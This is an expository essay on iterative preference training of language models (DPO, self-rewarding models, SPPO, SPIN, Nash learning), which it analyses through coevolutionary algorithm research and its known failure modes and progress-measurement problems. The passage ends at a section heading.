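# Failure modes of self-generated preference training, read through coevolution research

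## Preference loops and coevolutionary algorithms

A preference loop trains a language model in rounds, using comparisons between answers the model itself has written. In each round, the model writes several answers to each of many prompts, an evaluator picks the better and worse ones, and developers train the model to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. The next round starts with the updated model. The evaluator can be a human, a separate model that outputs scores, another language model, or the model being trained.

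Coevolutionary algorithms search for good designs by imitating natural selection, scoring each design in contests against opponents that are also changing. Researchers have used them since about 1990 and have documented half a dozen ways the search can go wrong while the scores look fine. Self-generated preference training is similar enough that it might fail in the same ways, but whether it does depends on the mechanics of both procedures.

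### One round on one prompt

For any prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. Sampling an answer means drawing one at random from that distribution. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model that has only been pretrained on bulk text merely continues text. Developers therefore usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers before training it on comparisons.

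Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, pitched at a ten-year-old. A typical round then runs as follows.

1. Sample $K$ answers from the current policy, say four.
2. Have the evaluator score each one. Suppose the scores are 2, 4.3, 3 and 3.7.
3. Take the highest-scoring answer as the chosen answer $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring as the rejected answer $y_l$. If all four scores are equal, drop the prompt.
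4. Do the same for thousands of other prompts and train the policy on the resulting pairs.
5. Save the trained policy as a checkpoint and return to step 1 with it.

This recipe discards the two middle answers and the size of the gap between scores, so a pair scored 4.3 and 2 counts the same as a pair scored 4.3 and 4.2.

### From comparisons to a training signal

Step 4 needs a rule that turns "this answer beat that one" into a change in the model's parameters. The standard rule starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

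$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward answer has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, it has a 95% chance. Since each answer gets a single number, the model cannot represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

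In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then train the policy to earn high reward from it. They do not let the policy chase reward without limit. The objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

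The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy producing the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

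The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reaches this objective without a separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over all possible answers. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the two models' probabilities alone. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for the quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the implicit reward. The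 loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the last bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The $\sigma$ factor gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected answer and shrinks as the chosen answer's reward overtakes it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

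A small $\beta$ lets the policy move much further from the reference model before a pair's weight becomes small. When training starts from the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer then rises by 10 and that of the rejected answer falls by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are now $+1$ and $-1$, and the weight is $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12. With $\beta = 1$, a shift of only 1 in each direction would give the same weight.

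In a preference loop, the loss can fall even while both answers become less probable, because it depends only on the gap between their implicit rewards. The gradient also doesn't depend on whether the evaluator's comparison was correct. If the evaluator reverses a pair that the policy currently ranks correctly, that pair gets a weight above one half, which is more than it would get if it were labeled correctly.

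DPO as first published was a single pass over a fixed set of human comparisons. Running it in rounds requires choosing a reference model for each round. One common choice, used in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), is the model that the round starts from. The KL penalty then ties each checkpoint to the previous one, with no penalty for total drift from the first. By the formula for $\pi^*$, if the evaluator never changes and each round reaches its exact optimum, every round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. $T$ rounds at strength $\beta$ therefore end at the same policy as one round at strength $\beta/T$. Real training doesn't meet these conditions exactly, but three rounds probably allow considerably more drift than the stated $\beta$ suggests.

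### Self-rewarding language models

In the best-known complete example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the policy judged its own answers. The experiment started from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B and ran for three iterations. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions with answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The second and third used DPO.

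In each DPO round, a separate, frozen model wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones. The policy sampled four answers to each prompt, then scored its own answers out of 5, using a grading prompt that assigned one point to each of five criteria (relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise). Because the scores varied between samples, the researchers averaged three for each answer. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and discarded ties. This gave 3,964 pairs for the first DPO round and 6,942 for the second, both with $\beta = 0.1$.

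GPT-4, as an outside judge on 256 test prompts, preferred the second checkpoint to the first in 55.5% of cases and the first in 11.7%, with the rest tied. The third checkpoint beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the win rate is how often GPT-4 rates a model's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4% across the three checkpoints.

More surprisingly, the policy's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% to 81.7%, although neither DPO round added grading examples. So the evaluator was changing along with the policy, and by this measure improving.

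There are several reasons to read the gains cautiously. Answers grew about 2.3 times longer between the first and third checkpoints, and Yuan and colleagues note that length is known to correlate with judged quality. Human graders agreed with the trend, but they were the researchers themselves, working blind, and they graded only 50 prompts. Scores on some standard question-answering and mathematics tests fell over the two DPO rounds. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, dropped from 57.5% to 53.1%. The loop also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions during training and decide when to stop. The researchers expected the effect to saturate, but two rounds are too few to show where.

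### Preference loops in 2025 and 2026

Models are now trained on automatic checks as well as preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run the tests, which Wang and colleagues describe as a stronger signal than subjective comparisons. Comparisons remain the natural choice where no such check exists.

Researchers still use loops of several DPO rounds to train specialised models. *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* (2026) trains a model to write supplements, auxiliary text meant to help an AI agent with its task, and each round's model generates the training data for the next. It adds a standard likelihood term to the DPO loss. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains an inverter, a model that reconstructs text from another model's internal activations, for up to six rounds. Most of the gain came in the first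 few rounds, and repetition within outputs grew as training went on, so the researchers chose a checkpoint by its validation score rather than taking the last one. Like Yuan and colleagues, they found that fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone achieved little, which suggests that much of the gain comes from contrasting chosen answers with rejected ones.

In a third 2026 paper, *TPMM-DPO*, plain iterative DPO got worse with another round of training, as its length-adjusted win rate fell from 28.7 in the second round to 23.4 in the third. With an average of past checkpoints as the reference model, the third-round win rate was 31.6, and with learned weights on those checkpoints it was 38.8.

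The source of the comparisons also varies widely. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continued training of a large model, uses DPO to restore abilities that earlier training stages had weakened. A pool of open-weight models writes the answers. A judge compares them two at a time, and each answer's rank is the number of comparisons it wins. The researchers exclude models from the judge's own family to keep the judge from favouring answers like its own. The policy's own answer is used only as a rejected answer, and only if it ranked third or lower. At the other extreme, the theoretical analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward, so an answer scores well exactly when the policy was already likely to produce it. These are all research recipes, so they are weak evidence about how the largest companies train their products.

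### Evolution against a moving opponent

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions over generations. In each generation, it scores the candidates with a fitness function, picks parents with a bias towards high scores, recombines them and adds small random mutations to produce offspring, and replaces the old population with the new one. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) gives a toy example that starts with 100 random strings of 19 characters, where fitness is the number of characters that match a target phrase. The target appeared in generation 44, after the program had tried 4,500 of roughly $6 \times 10^{32}$ possible strings.

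That example works because the programmer could write down the fitness function, which is often impossible. Cartlidge mentions tennis ability, which is hard to define as a formula, although anyone can see who won a match. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Natural Computing*, describes coevolutionary algorithms as methods for such problems that base selection on the combined outcomes of many interactions. In the competitive form, candidates face opponents or test problems that evolve in response to them. This description is loose, and which preference loops qualify depends on the exact definition.

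The experiment that launched the field used coevolution even though its problem already had a good fitness function. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of exchanges, which are instructions of the form "compare items $i$ and $j$, and swap them if they are out of order". It must sort every possible input, using as few exchanges as possible. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts everything, so $2^{16}$ tests (65,536) are enough to verify a network for 16 items. The best known 16-item network shrank from 65 exchanges in 1962 to 63, then 62, and then 60 in 1969, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

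Hillis first ran an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It had 65,536 networks on a two-dimensional grid, mating took place between neighbours, and only the better-scoring half of the population contributed to the next generation. A network's score was the share of a random sample of input lists that it sorted correctly. To help the search along, he started every network with the same 32 exchanges that open most of the best known designs. After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, no better than the 1962 method. (Later retellings, including Cartlidge's, put the figure at 64.)

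Hillis traced the stall to two causes. The first was local optima. Once a decent network had spread through the population, nearly every change made it worse before it could become better. The second was that the tests became too easy. After the first few generations, almost every viable network sorted almost every test list, so random lists that had earlier separated good networks from bad ones now "provided little information about differential fitness".

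He responded by letting the tests evolve too. A second population, which he called parasites, lived on the same grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 input lists, and its score was the number of those lists that the network at the same grid location failed to sort. Parasites that exposed flaws multiplied. When many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exploited it spread until the networks lost the flaw or died out. This kept the tests informative and made it harder for the population to settle on one imperfect design. The best network from these runs had 61 exchanges, one more than the record.

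Hillis's comparison is less conclusive than its fame suggests. He reports the best network from each condition without giving the number of runs or the spread of results. The runs with parasites also continued for tens of thousands of generations, though this probably matters less than it seems to, because the systems with fixed criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred. His explanation of why they got stuck is arguably the more durable finding, and it does not depend on the exact number of exchanges.

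### The numbers game

Sorting networks are too complicated for studying why coevolution fails, so researchers mostly use a much simpler problem, the numbers game, which Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, introduced. In its basic form each individual is a string of 100 bits, and its value is the number of ones. The goal is to reach 100. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that could read the value directly would find this trivial. The coevolutionary algorithm cannot read it, and sees only the outcomes of contests. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being*, write the scoring rule for an individual $a$ against an opponent $b$ as

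$$\text{score}(a,b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a > b \\ 0.5 & \text{if } a = b \\ 0 & \text{if } a < b \end{cases}$$

and average it over a small sample of opponents, five in their experiments, from the other population. A candidate with value 40 that meets tests with values 30, 38, 40, 45 and 52 gets 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, an average of 0.5. Against five tests of value 30 it would get a perfect score, and so would a candidate with value 31.

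The experimenter, unlike the algorithm, can count the ones at any time and compare the scores with what has actually happened. Very few real problems allow this. Researchers also play the game with points $(x, y)$ on a plane as the candidates. Under the simplest rule, which Funes and Pujals call the sum game in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, the point with the larger $x + y$ wins. Other rules produce circular preferences or reward progress on only one coordinate.

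### What can go wrong

Cartlidge and Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe the known failures of coevolution, all of which stem from scoring candidates relative to one another:

- In disengagement, one side beats the other so thoroughly that all candidates get the same score, and selection has nothing to act on.
- In cycling, populations abandon strategies and later rediscover them, as in an endless game of rock-paper-scissors. Intransitivity, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, makes this more likely.
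- Forgetting is the loss of an ability once current opponents no longer punish its absence.
- Overspecialisation is improvement on whatever the current opponents happen to test, at the expense of everything else that matters.
- A mediocre stable state is a poor outcome that neither side has any incentive to leave, for example two chess players who each throw every game they play as black.

All of these are hard to notice from inside the system. A score of 0.6 in generation 10 is measured against different opponents than a score of 0.6 in generation 500, so Cartlidge considers the usual graph of fitness over time uninformative for coevolution. A rising curve may mean that the candidates got better or only that their opponents got worse.

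## Which preference loops are coevolutionary

Candidates affect one another's chances in almost any selection process, so we can only tell which preference loops are coevolutionary by using a strict definition, such as Cartlidge's.

### An exact definition

The definition of a coevolutionary system depends on distinguishing two senses of fitness. A candidate's fitness propensity is its expected reproductive success in a given environment, and its fitness realization is the number of offspring it actually has. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the twins differ in realization but not in propensity. In an evolutionary algorithm, the propensity is the score that sets a candidate's chance of reproducing. Scoring is often noisy, so a candidate's true propensity is the average around which its scores vary. A system is coevolutionary if and only if each candidate's true propensity varies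 with other candidates or traits that are themselves evolving in response.

Scoring candidates with a static function is therefore ordinary evolution. So is scoring them in contests against fixed opponents, or against random opponents from a source that does not evolve. Individual scores may vary depending on which opponents are drawn, but their average does not change. Contests within a single evolving population, however, are coevolution.

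Cartlidge reached this definition by loosening one that the biologist Janzen published in 1980, which required two populations, each adapting to the other. The looser version still requires reciprocity, meaning each side must change because of the other. But it allows the coevolving traits to be in one population or even on one genome, as with the peacock's tail and the peahen's preference for it. It also allows long gaps between one side's change and the other's response. These allowances matter for language models, where the opponent is often an old copy of the policy that stays fixed for a whole round.

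Relative selection is different from relative scoring. An answer that scores 3.7 may be the best of four in one batch and second best in another, so whether it is chosen depends on the other answers in the batch. This happens in ordinary evolution too. A loop meets the definition of coevolution only if the score itself would also change.

Cartlidge also points out that when scores are relative, the order of two candidates can reverse because their opponents changed, even if neither candidate did. This can't happen with a static function, which scores each candidate independently of the others.

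### A frozen reward model

Repeated rounds of DPO are ordinary evolution rather than coevolution when a frozen reward model scores each answer independently of the others. The answers are the candidates, and the reward model's scoring is the test. Only the policy changes between rounds, so a given answer gets the same score in round 10 as in round 1. The outside signal is the set of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

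A loop with a fixed evaluator can still fail, because the evaluator may stop making useful distinctions between outputs. Hillis's first search stalled in much the same way against random lists that never adapted to it.

Iterative DPO doesn't always use a fixed score, though. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran iterative DPO as a baseline with PairRM, a small frozen model that compares two answers at a time. For each prompt, they sampled five answers from the current policy and ranked each by its average margin over all five, so an answer's score depends on the policy's other current answers. This version is coevolutionary by Cartlidge's definition, although it uses the same DPO loss.

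### Moving opponents under a fixed judge

The method that Wu and colleagues proposed, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), makes this dependence explicit. The reward for an answer is its win rate against the current policy, and the ideal update from one checkpoint to the next is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the chance that the judge prefers $y$ to a random answer from $\pi_t$. This is the formula for the optimal DPO policy with the latest checkpoint as the reference model, $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$, and a win rate in place of a fixed reward.

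Wu and colleagues estimated each win rate from the five sampled answers and kept the best and the worst. They trained the policy so that $\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ for each of these two answers approached $\eta$ times the amount by which its win rate exceeded one half. Three rounds, each on a fresh third of about 60,000 prompts, raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 17.1% to 28.5%. The policy supplies both the candidates and the tests, and the outside signal is PairRM, which was trained on human preferences and stays fixed.

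The judge determines how much the moving opponent matters. If the judge's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the answer with the higher reward has the higher win rate against every opponent, and the opponent affects only the size of the gap between the two win rates. For example, answers with rewards 1 and 0 win 73% and 50% of the time against answers with reward 0, and 1.8% and 0.7% of the time against answers with reward 5. Such a loop still satisfies the definition, even though changing the opponent never reverses the ranking.

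Reversals occur only when preferences are circular. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three equally common types of people. Pooled, they prefer answer 2 to answer 1, answer 1 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 2, each with probability 2/3. Answer 2 outscores answer 3 against a policy that always gives answer 1, but answer 3 outscores answer 2 against a policy that always gives answer 3.

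Munos and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They keep the judge fixed and add a KL penalty towards the starting policy $\mu$, which also stays fixed. The opponent is a mixture of the current and starting policies:

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)^{1-m}\, \mu(y \mid x)^{m}, \qquad 0 \le m \le 1$$

The policy plays itself when $m = 0$ and a frozen opponent when $m = 1$, so changing the mixing weight $m$ moves the method between self-play and ordinary evolution. Few other experiments vary this one feature so directly.

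Munos and colleagues tried several settings on a summarisation task, with the large language model PaLM 2 as an outside judge. The self-play policy beat the policy trained against the frozen opponent in 79% of comparisons, and the policy trained with $m = 0.125$ beat the self-play policy in 59%. The self-play policy also beat the starting policy more often, 98% of the time compared with 94% for the frozen-opponent policy, even though the latter had trained specifically to beat that opponent. One possible reason is that a policy learns little from a fixed opponent once it nearly always wins. These results are only suggestive, because the researchers did not tune each method separately, and they note that later work with separate tuning got somewhat different results.

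Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, dispensed with the judge. In each round of their method, SPIN, the previous checkpoint answers prompts from an existing dataset. A DPO-style loss then treats the dataset's answer as chosen and the checkpoint's answer as rejected. The new policy is the candidate, and its task is to tell the dataset's answers from those of its predecessor, which serves as the test. That task gets harder as the predecessor improves, so SPIN is coevolutionary. But its target never moves. If each round reaches its exact optimum,

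$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y \mid x)^{\,1-1/\lambda}\; p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)^{\,1/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, one round lands exactly on the dataset's distribution, whatever the opponent was. With $\lambda = 2$, each round halves the remaining gap in log-probability, apart from normalisation. With $\lambda$ below one half, the update overshoots by more than the gap it started from. This fits the advice from Chen and colleagues to raise $\lambda$ as the policy nears the target.

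SPIN's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 in four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second added 1.3, and later gains approached zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how well the policy can perform. They describe the target as human answers, but in this experiment the answers came from dialogues generated by OpenAI's models.

Recent successors keep the judge fixed and alter other parts of the loop. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts SPPO's preference margins according to how similar the two answers are in meaning. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) adds each new comparison to a growing dataset, so earlier comparisons continue to shape the policy. SPIN does something similar over a shorter span, mixing the previous round's generated answers with the new ones.

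### Judges that move

In the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, the policy's answers are the candidates and its grading is the test. The policy scores each answer separately, so an answer's score doesn't depend directly on an opponent. However, the grader changes with the policy because they share weights.

Cartlidge allows coevolving traits to share a genome, so the shared weights don't rule out coevolution. It is harder to show that each trait evolves in response to the other. A peahen's preference affects which offspring she has, so selection acts on the preference as well as on the tail. The self-rewarding loop doesn't reward the policy for grading well or badly. Its grading changes as a side effect, just as one gene can influence several traits. The definition doesn't settle whether this counts as evolving in response, but drift seems a better description than coevolution.

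The outside signal is also weaker than it looks, because the human examples affect the DPO rounds only through the starting weights and the style of the new prompts. Yuan and colleagues report that the policy can also write the prompts in place of the frozen model, which removes another fixed part. The only outside judgement of answers in these rounds is Claude 2's, which is used in deciding when to stop.

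Developers can also retrain a separate reward model each round, on comparisons between the latest policy's answers. A Bradley-Terry reward works like a chess rating, which summarises results against the opponents a player happened to meet. Munos and colleagues explain that when real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting rewards depend on which answers the policy wrote, so they would differ from round to round even with unlimited data. The policy and the reward model then change each other, which makes the loop coevolutionary.

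If preferences did fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the policy kept writing the same range of answers, unlimited data would give the same rewards every round, up to a constant. The loop would then reduce to the frozen case. Munos and colleagues expect a judge that takes two answers as input to be much less sensitive to the policy, because the probability that people prefer one given answer to another doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. With limited data, even that kind of judge is more accurate on some answers than on others. A reward model retrained on new human comparisons has a stronger outside signal than any of the other judges, because people provide new comparisons every round.

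### Proposers and solvers

The closest match to Hillis's experiment is a loop in which one model writes problems and another tries to solve them. The solver is the candidate, like Hillis's networks, and the problems are the tests, like his lists. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, call the two sides of such a system learners and teachers. If training rewards the proposer for problems that the solver gets wrong, each side changes in response to the other, so the loop is coevolutionary. If the proposer never learns from the solver's results, it only supplies random tests.

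This verdict applies to the solver as a whole, not to its individual answers. Where a program can check the work, the correctness of an answer to a given problem never changes, but the solver's average score changes because the problems do. The checker, which is the outside signal, determines which answers are correct but not which problems come up.

### Fixed, relative and drifting evaluators

The cases differ in what an answer's score depends on:

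- A fixed evaluator gives a score $s(x,y)$ that depends only on the prompt and the answer.
- A relative evaluator applies a constant rule to changing opponents or problems. In SPPO, the score is $s(x,y;\pi_t)$.
- A drifting evaluator gives a score $s_t(x,y)$, because the rule itself changes between rounds.

| Loop | Candidate and test | What changes | Outside signal | Evaluator | Coevolutionary? |
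|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a frozen reward model | Answers; reward model's scores | Policy | Human comparisons behind the reward model | Fixed | No |
| Win rate against the frozen starting policy | Answers; starting policy's answers | Policy | Frozen judge | Fixed | No |
| SPPO, Nash-type self-play | Answers; current policy's answers | Policy, in both roles | Frozen judge | Relative | Yes |
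| SPIN | New policy; previous checkpoint's answers | Policy, in both roles | Dataset answers, always chosen | Relative | Yes, with a fixed target |
| Self-judging | Answers; the policy's own grading | Answering and grading, through the same weights | Seed data, mostly through the starting weights | Drifting | Borderline |
| Retrained reward model | Answers; reward model's scores | Policy and reward model | New human comparisons each round | Drifting | Yes, unless preferences fit Bradley-Terry |
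| Proposer and solver | Solver; proposer's problems | Both models | Answer checker, where one exists | Relative | Yes, if the proposer learns from the solver's results |

### The argument from analogy

Calling a loop coevolutionary does not show that it will fail like a coevolutionary algorithm. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Coevolutionary algorithms fail in the ways that researchers have documented.
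2. They fail because their scores are relative or changing, and not because of some other feature of evolutionary algorithms.
3. Some preference loops have relative or changing scores.

Experiments since 1990 support the claim about failures, and the cases above support the claim about preference loops. Most of the doubt is about what causes the failures. Cartlidge traces them to relative scoring, and the numbers game, which contains little else, reproduces some of them. But the numbers game normally also has populations and mutation, and preference loops differ from it in several ways that could matter.

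A judge is not rewarded for defeating the policy, whether it is a separate model such as PairRM or the policy grading itself. Hillis's parasites multiplied by exposing flaws, so selection favored the ones that found them. Without that pressure, the loop loses some of the danger of coevolution but also some of the benefit, because nothing keeps the tests difficult. A collusive, mediocre stable state is also less likely, since it requires two sides that both benefit from it.

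An opponent in self-play does have such an incentive, because training pushes it to win. But with a Bradley-Terry judge, the best reply to every opponent is the same highest-reward answer, so there is no particular weakness to exploit. An arms race in which each side adapts to the other's specific strategy needs either a judge with circular preferences or a proposer.

Sharing weights can limit how far one side gets ahead of the other. When two populations are separate, one can become much stronger, as Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge showed in the numbers game by biasing mutation in favour of one side. A policy that plays its current self cannot get ahead of its opponent, because its average win rate is always one half, and SPIN's opponent is only one round behind. This form of disengagement is therefore mainly a risk for proposers and solvers, and for policies that face an old or frozen opponent.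 Shared weights are more worrying in self-judging, because the model can make the same error when answering and grading, with no independent judge to catch it.

Replacing mutation with gradients changes what happens after the signal disappears. In the numbers game, mutation continues when selection stops, so a disengaged population drifts. If three quarters of its mutations set a bit to zero, it drifts towards a value of 25 out of 100 and loses any gains above that. A preference loop that drops tied pairs has nothing to train on when every pair is tied, so the policy stays where it is. SPPO behaves similarly, because its target for an answer with a win rate of one half is no change. A disengaged preference loop should therefore stall rather than regress, unless noise in the scores breaks the ties at random and training continues on meaningless pairs.

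The KL penalty has no counterpart in a standard evolutionary algorithm. In Nash learning it penalises every checkpoint's distance from one starting policy, and Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, to which their idealised algorithm converges. A strong penalty limits how far the policy can go wrong, but also how far it can improve. SPPO and SPIN, like many versions of iterative DPO, penalise only the distance from the latest checkpoint, so they can drift further from the start. SPIN's dataset still constrains it, but SPPO has only its judge, so SPPO is a closer match to coevolution than Nash learning is.

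### Is a policy a population?

A preference loop trains one policy, whereas a coevolutionary algorithm maintains a population of distinct individuals. However, a stochastic policy can be seen as a population already, with answers as the individuals and probabilities as their shares of the population.

The mathematics supports this reply quite well. SPPO's ideal update multiplies each answer's share by an exponential of its win rate, then rescales the shares to sum to one. This is selection in an infinitely large population without mutation. Suppose a policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the judge prefers B to A with probability 0.8. A's win rate against the policy is 0.47 and B's is 0.77. One update with $\eta = 1$ raises B's share from 10% to about 13%. By the time B's share reaches 90%, its win rate has fallen to 0.53, although the answer itself hasn't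 changed. Relative scoring has the same effect in the numbers game.

The picture is less accurate for real training than for the ideal update. Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000, so an answer with a win rate of 0.7 has a target log-probability 200 above its old one. One pass of training will almost certainly fall far short of that target, by an amount that probably varies between answers.

Sampling is another limit. In an evolutionary algorithm, a strategy that no individual carries is extinct until mutation produces it again. A language model normally leaves every answer some probability, which suggests that lost strategies should be easier to recover. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves that under a related update rule, answers with exponentially small probability can grow back exponentially fast. But a loop that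 samples five answers per prompt can reward only the answers it draws. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in about one batch in 2,000, so in practice it may be effectively extinct.

The answers also don't reproduce independently. In Hillis's grid, a change to one network left the others unchanged. In a language model, a gradient step that makes one answer more probable also shifts the probabilities of similar answers, including answers to other prompts. This could revive a lost ability that no comparison rewarded, or erase one that no comparison penalised. Neither can happen in a population whose members change only through selection on their own scores, so we can't use results about such populations to estimate how often either happens in a trained policy.

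## Apparent progress, forgetting and archives of past opponents

When the opponent or the evaluator changes between rounds, a policy can lose an ability while its training scores hold steady or rise. Coevolution researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s. They worked out how to measure progress after a run, and they began keeping old opponents in an archive so that candidates had to keep beating them.

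### The Red Queen effect

Species in a given group seem to go extinct at a constant rate, however long the group has had to adapt. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that this happens because their competitors, predators and prey are adapting too. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running just to stay in the same place.

The same effect makes relative scores hard to interpret. If predators and prey improve at the same pace, the predators' success rate stays flat. Nolfi and Floreano point out in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution* that a flat score can therefore accompany close mutual adaptation, but it can also accompany no change at all. Self-play between copies of one policy is the extreme case, because the average win rate is always one half.

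A changing evaluator can also make scores rise when the answers haven't improved. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between rewards, so the average reward can jump between rounds because the retrained reward model has a different zero point. A policy that grades its own answers may start giving higher scores to answers of the same quality. Having one frozen judge rescore the answers from every round fixes this, but it doesn't make win rates against different opponents comparable.

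### Local, historical and global progress

Thomas Miconi distinguished three kinds of progress, which Miconi and Channon define in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*. Each compares newer candidates with their predecessors, but against different opponents:

- Local progress means doing better against current opponents.
- Historical progress means doing better against the opponents of earlier generations.
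- Global progress means doing better against all possible opponents.

Selection acts only on local progress. People usually use "arms race" to mean historical progress. A developer wants global progress, which neither local nor historical progress guarantees.

Suppose a developer saves four checkpoints, M0 to M3, and each beats its predecessor in 60% of comparisons under a frozen judge. If each checkpoint had a single level of quality, as in a chess rating, these wins would add up. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, and three such steps give odds of $1.5^3$, or about 3.4 to 1. M3 should then beat M0 about 77% of the time. Instead, M3 beats M0 only 45% of the time. Suppose also that M2 beats M0 58% of the time and M3 beats M1 52% of the time. The full table of win rates, with each row's checkpoint playing each column's, is then:

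| | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 50 | 40 | 42 | 55 |
| M1 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| M2 | 58 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| M3 | 45 | 52 | 60 | 50 |

Performance against M0, in the first column, goes from 50% to 60%, then 58%, then 45%, so the last round undid the earlier progress against that opponent. A developer who compares only neighbouring checkpoints would miss this, because all three comparisons give 60%, which looks like steady improvement. The table doesn't show whether M3 is better or worse than M0 overall, because all four opponents come from the same run.

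Circular preferences could produce this pattern, and so could sampling error if the developer used too few prompts. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so 45% is only just distinguishable from a tie. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.1 points.

### Measuring progress on saved checkpoints

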